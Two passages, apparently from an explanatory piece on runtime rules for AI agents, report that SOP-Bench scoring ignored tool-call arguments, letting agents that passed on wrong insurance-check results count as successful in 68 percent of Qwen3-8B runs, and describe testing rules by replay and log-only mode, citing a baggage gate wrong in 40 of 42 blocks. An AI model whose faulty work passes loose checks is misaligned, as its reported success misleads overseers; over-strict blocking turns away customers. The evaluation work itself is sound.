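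A benchmark can miss such errors if its checks are loose. When Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on Amazon's SOP-Bench, they found that the scoring ignored the arguments of tool calls. In the patient registration procedure, agents have to pass on the results of earlier checks, such as whether the patient's insurance is valid. In 68 percent of the Qwen3-8B runs scored as successful without MENTOR, the agent passed on something else, but the mock registration tool still returned the stored answer.

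The shop can look for rules that are too loose by replaying runs that should fail, such as a payment without a validation, and for rules that are too strict by replaying runs that its staff have approved. It can also start a new rule in AgentLTL's mildest setting, which logs violations without blocking them. A rule like the baggage gate, which was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks, would soon stand out in the log before it turned away any customers.
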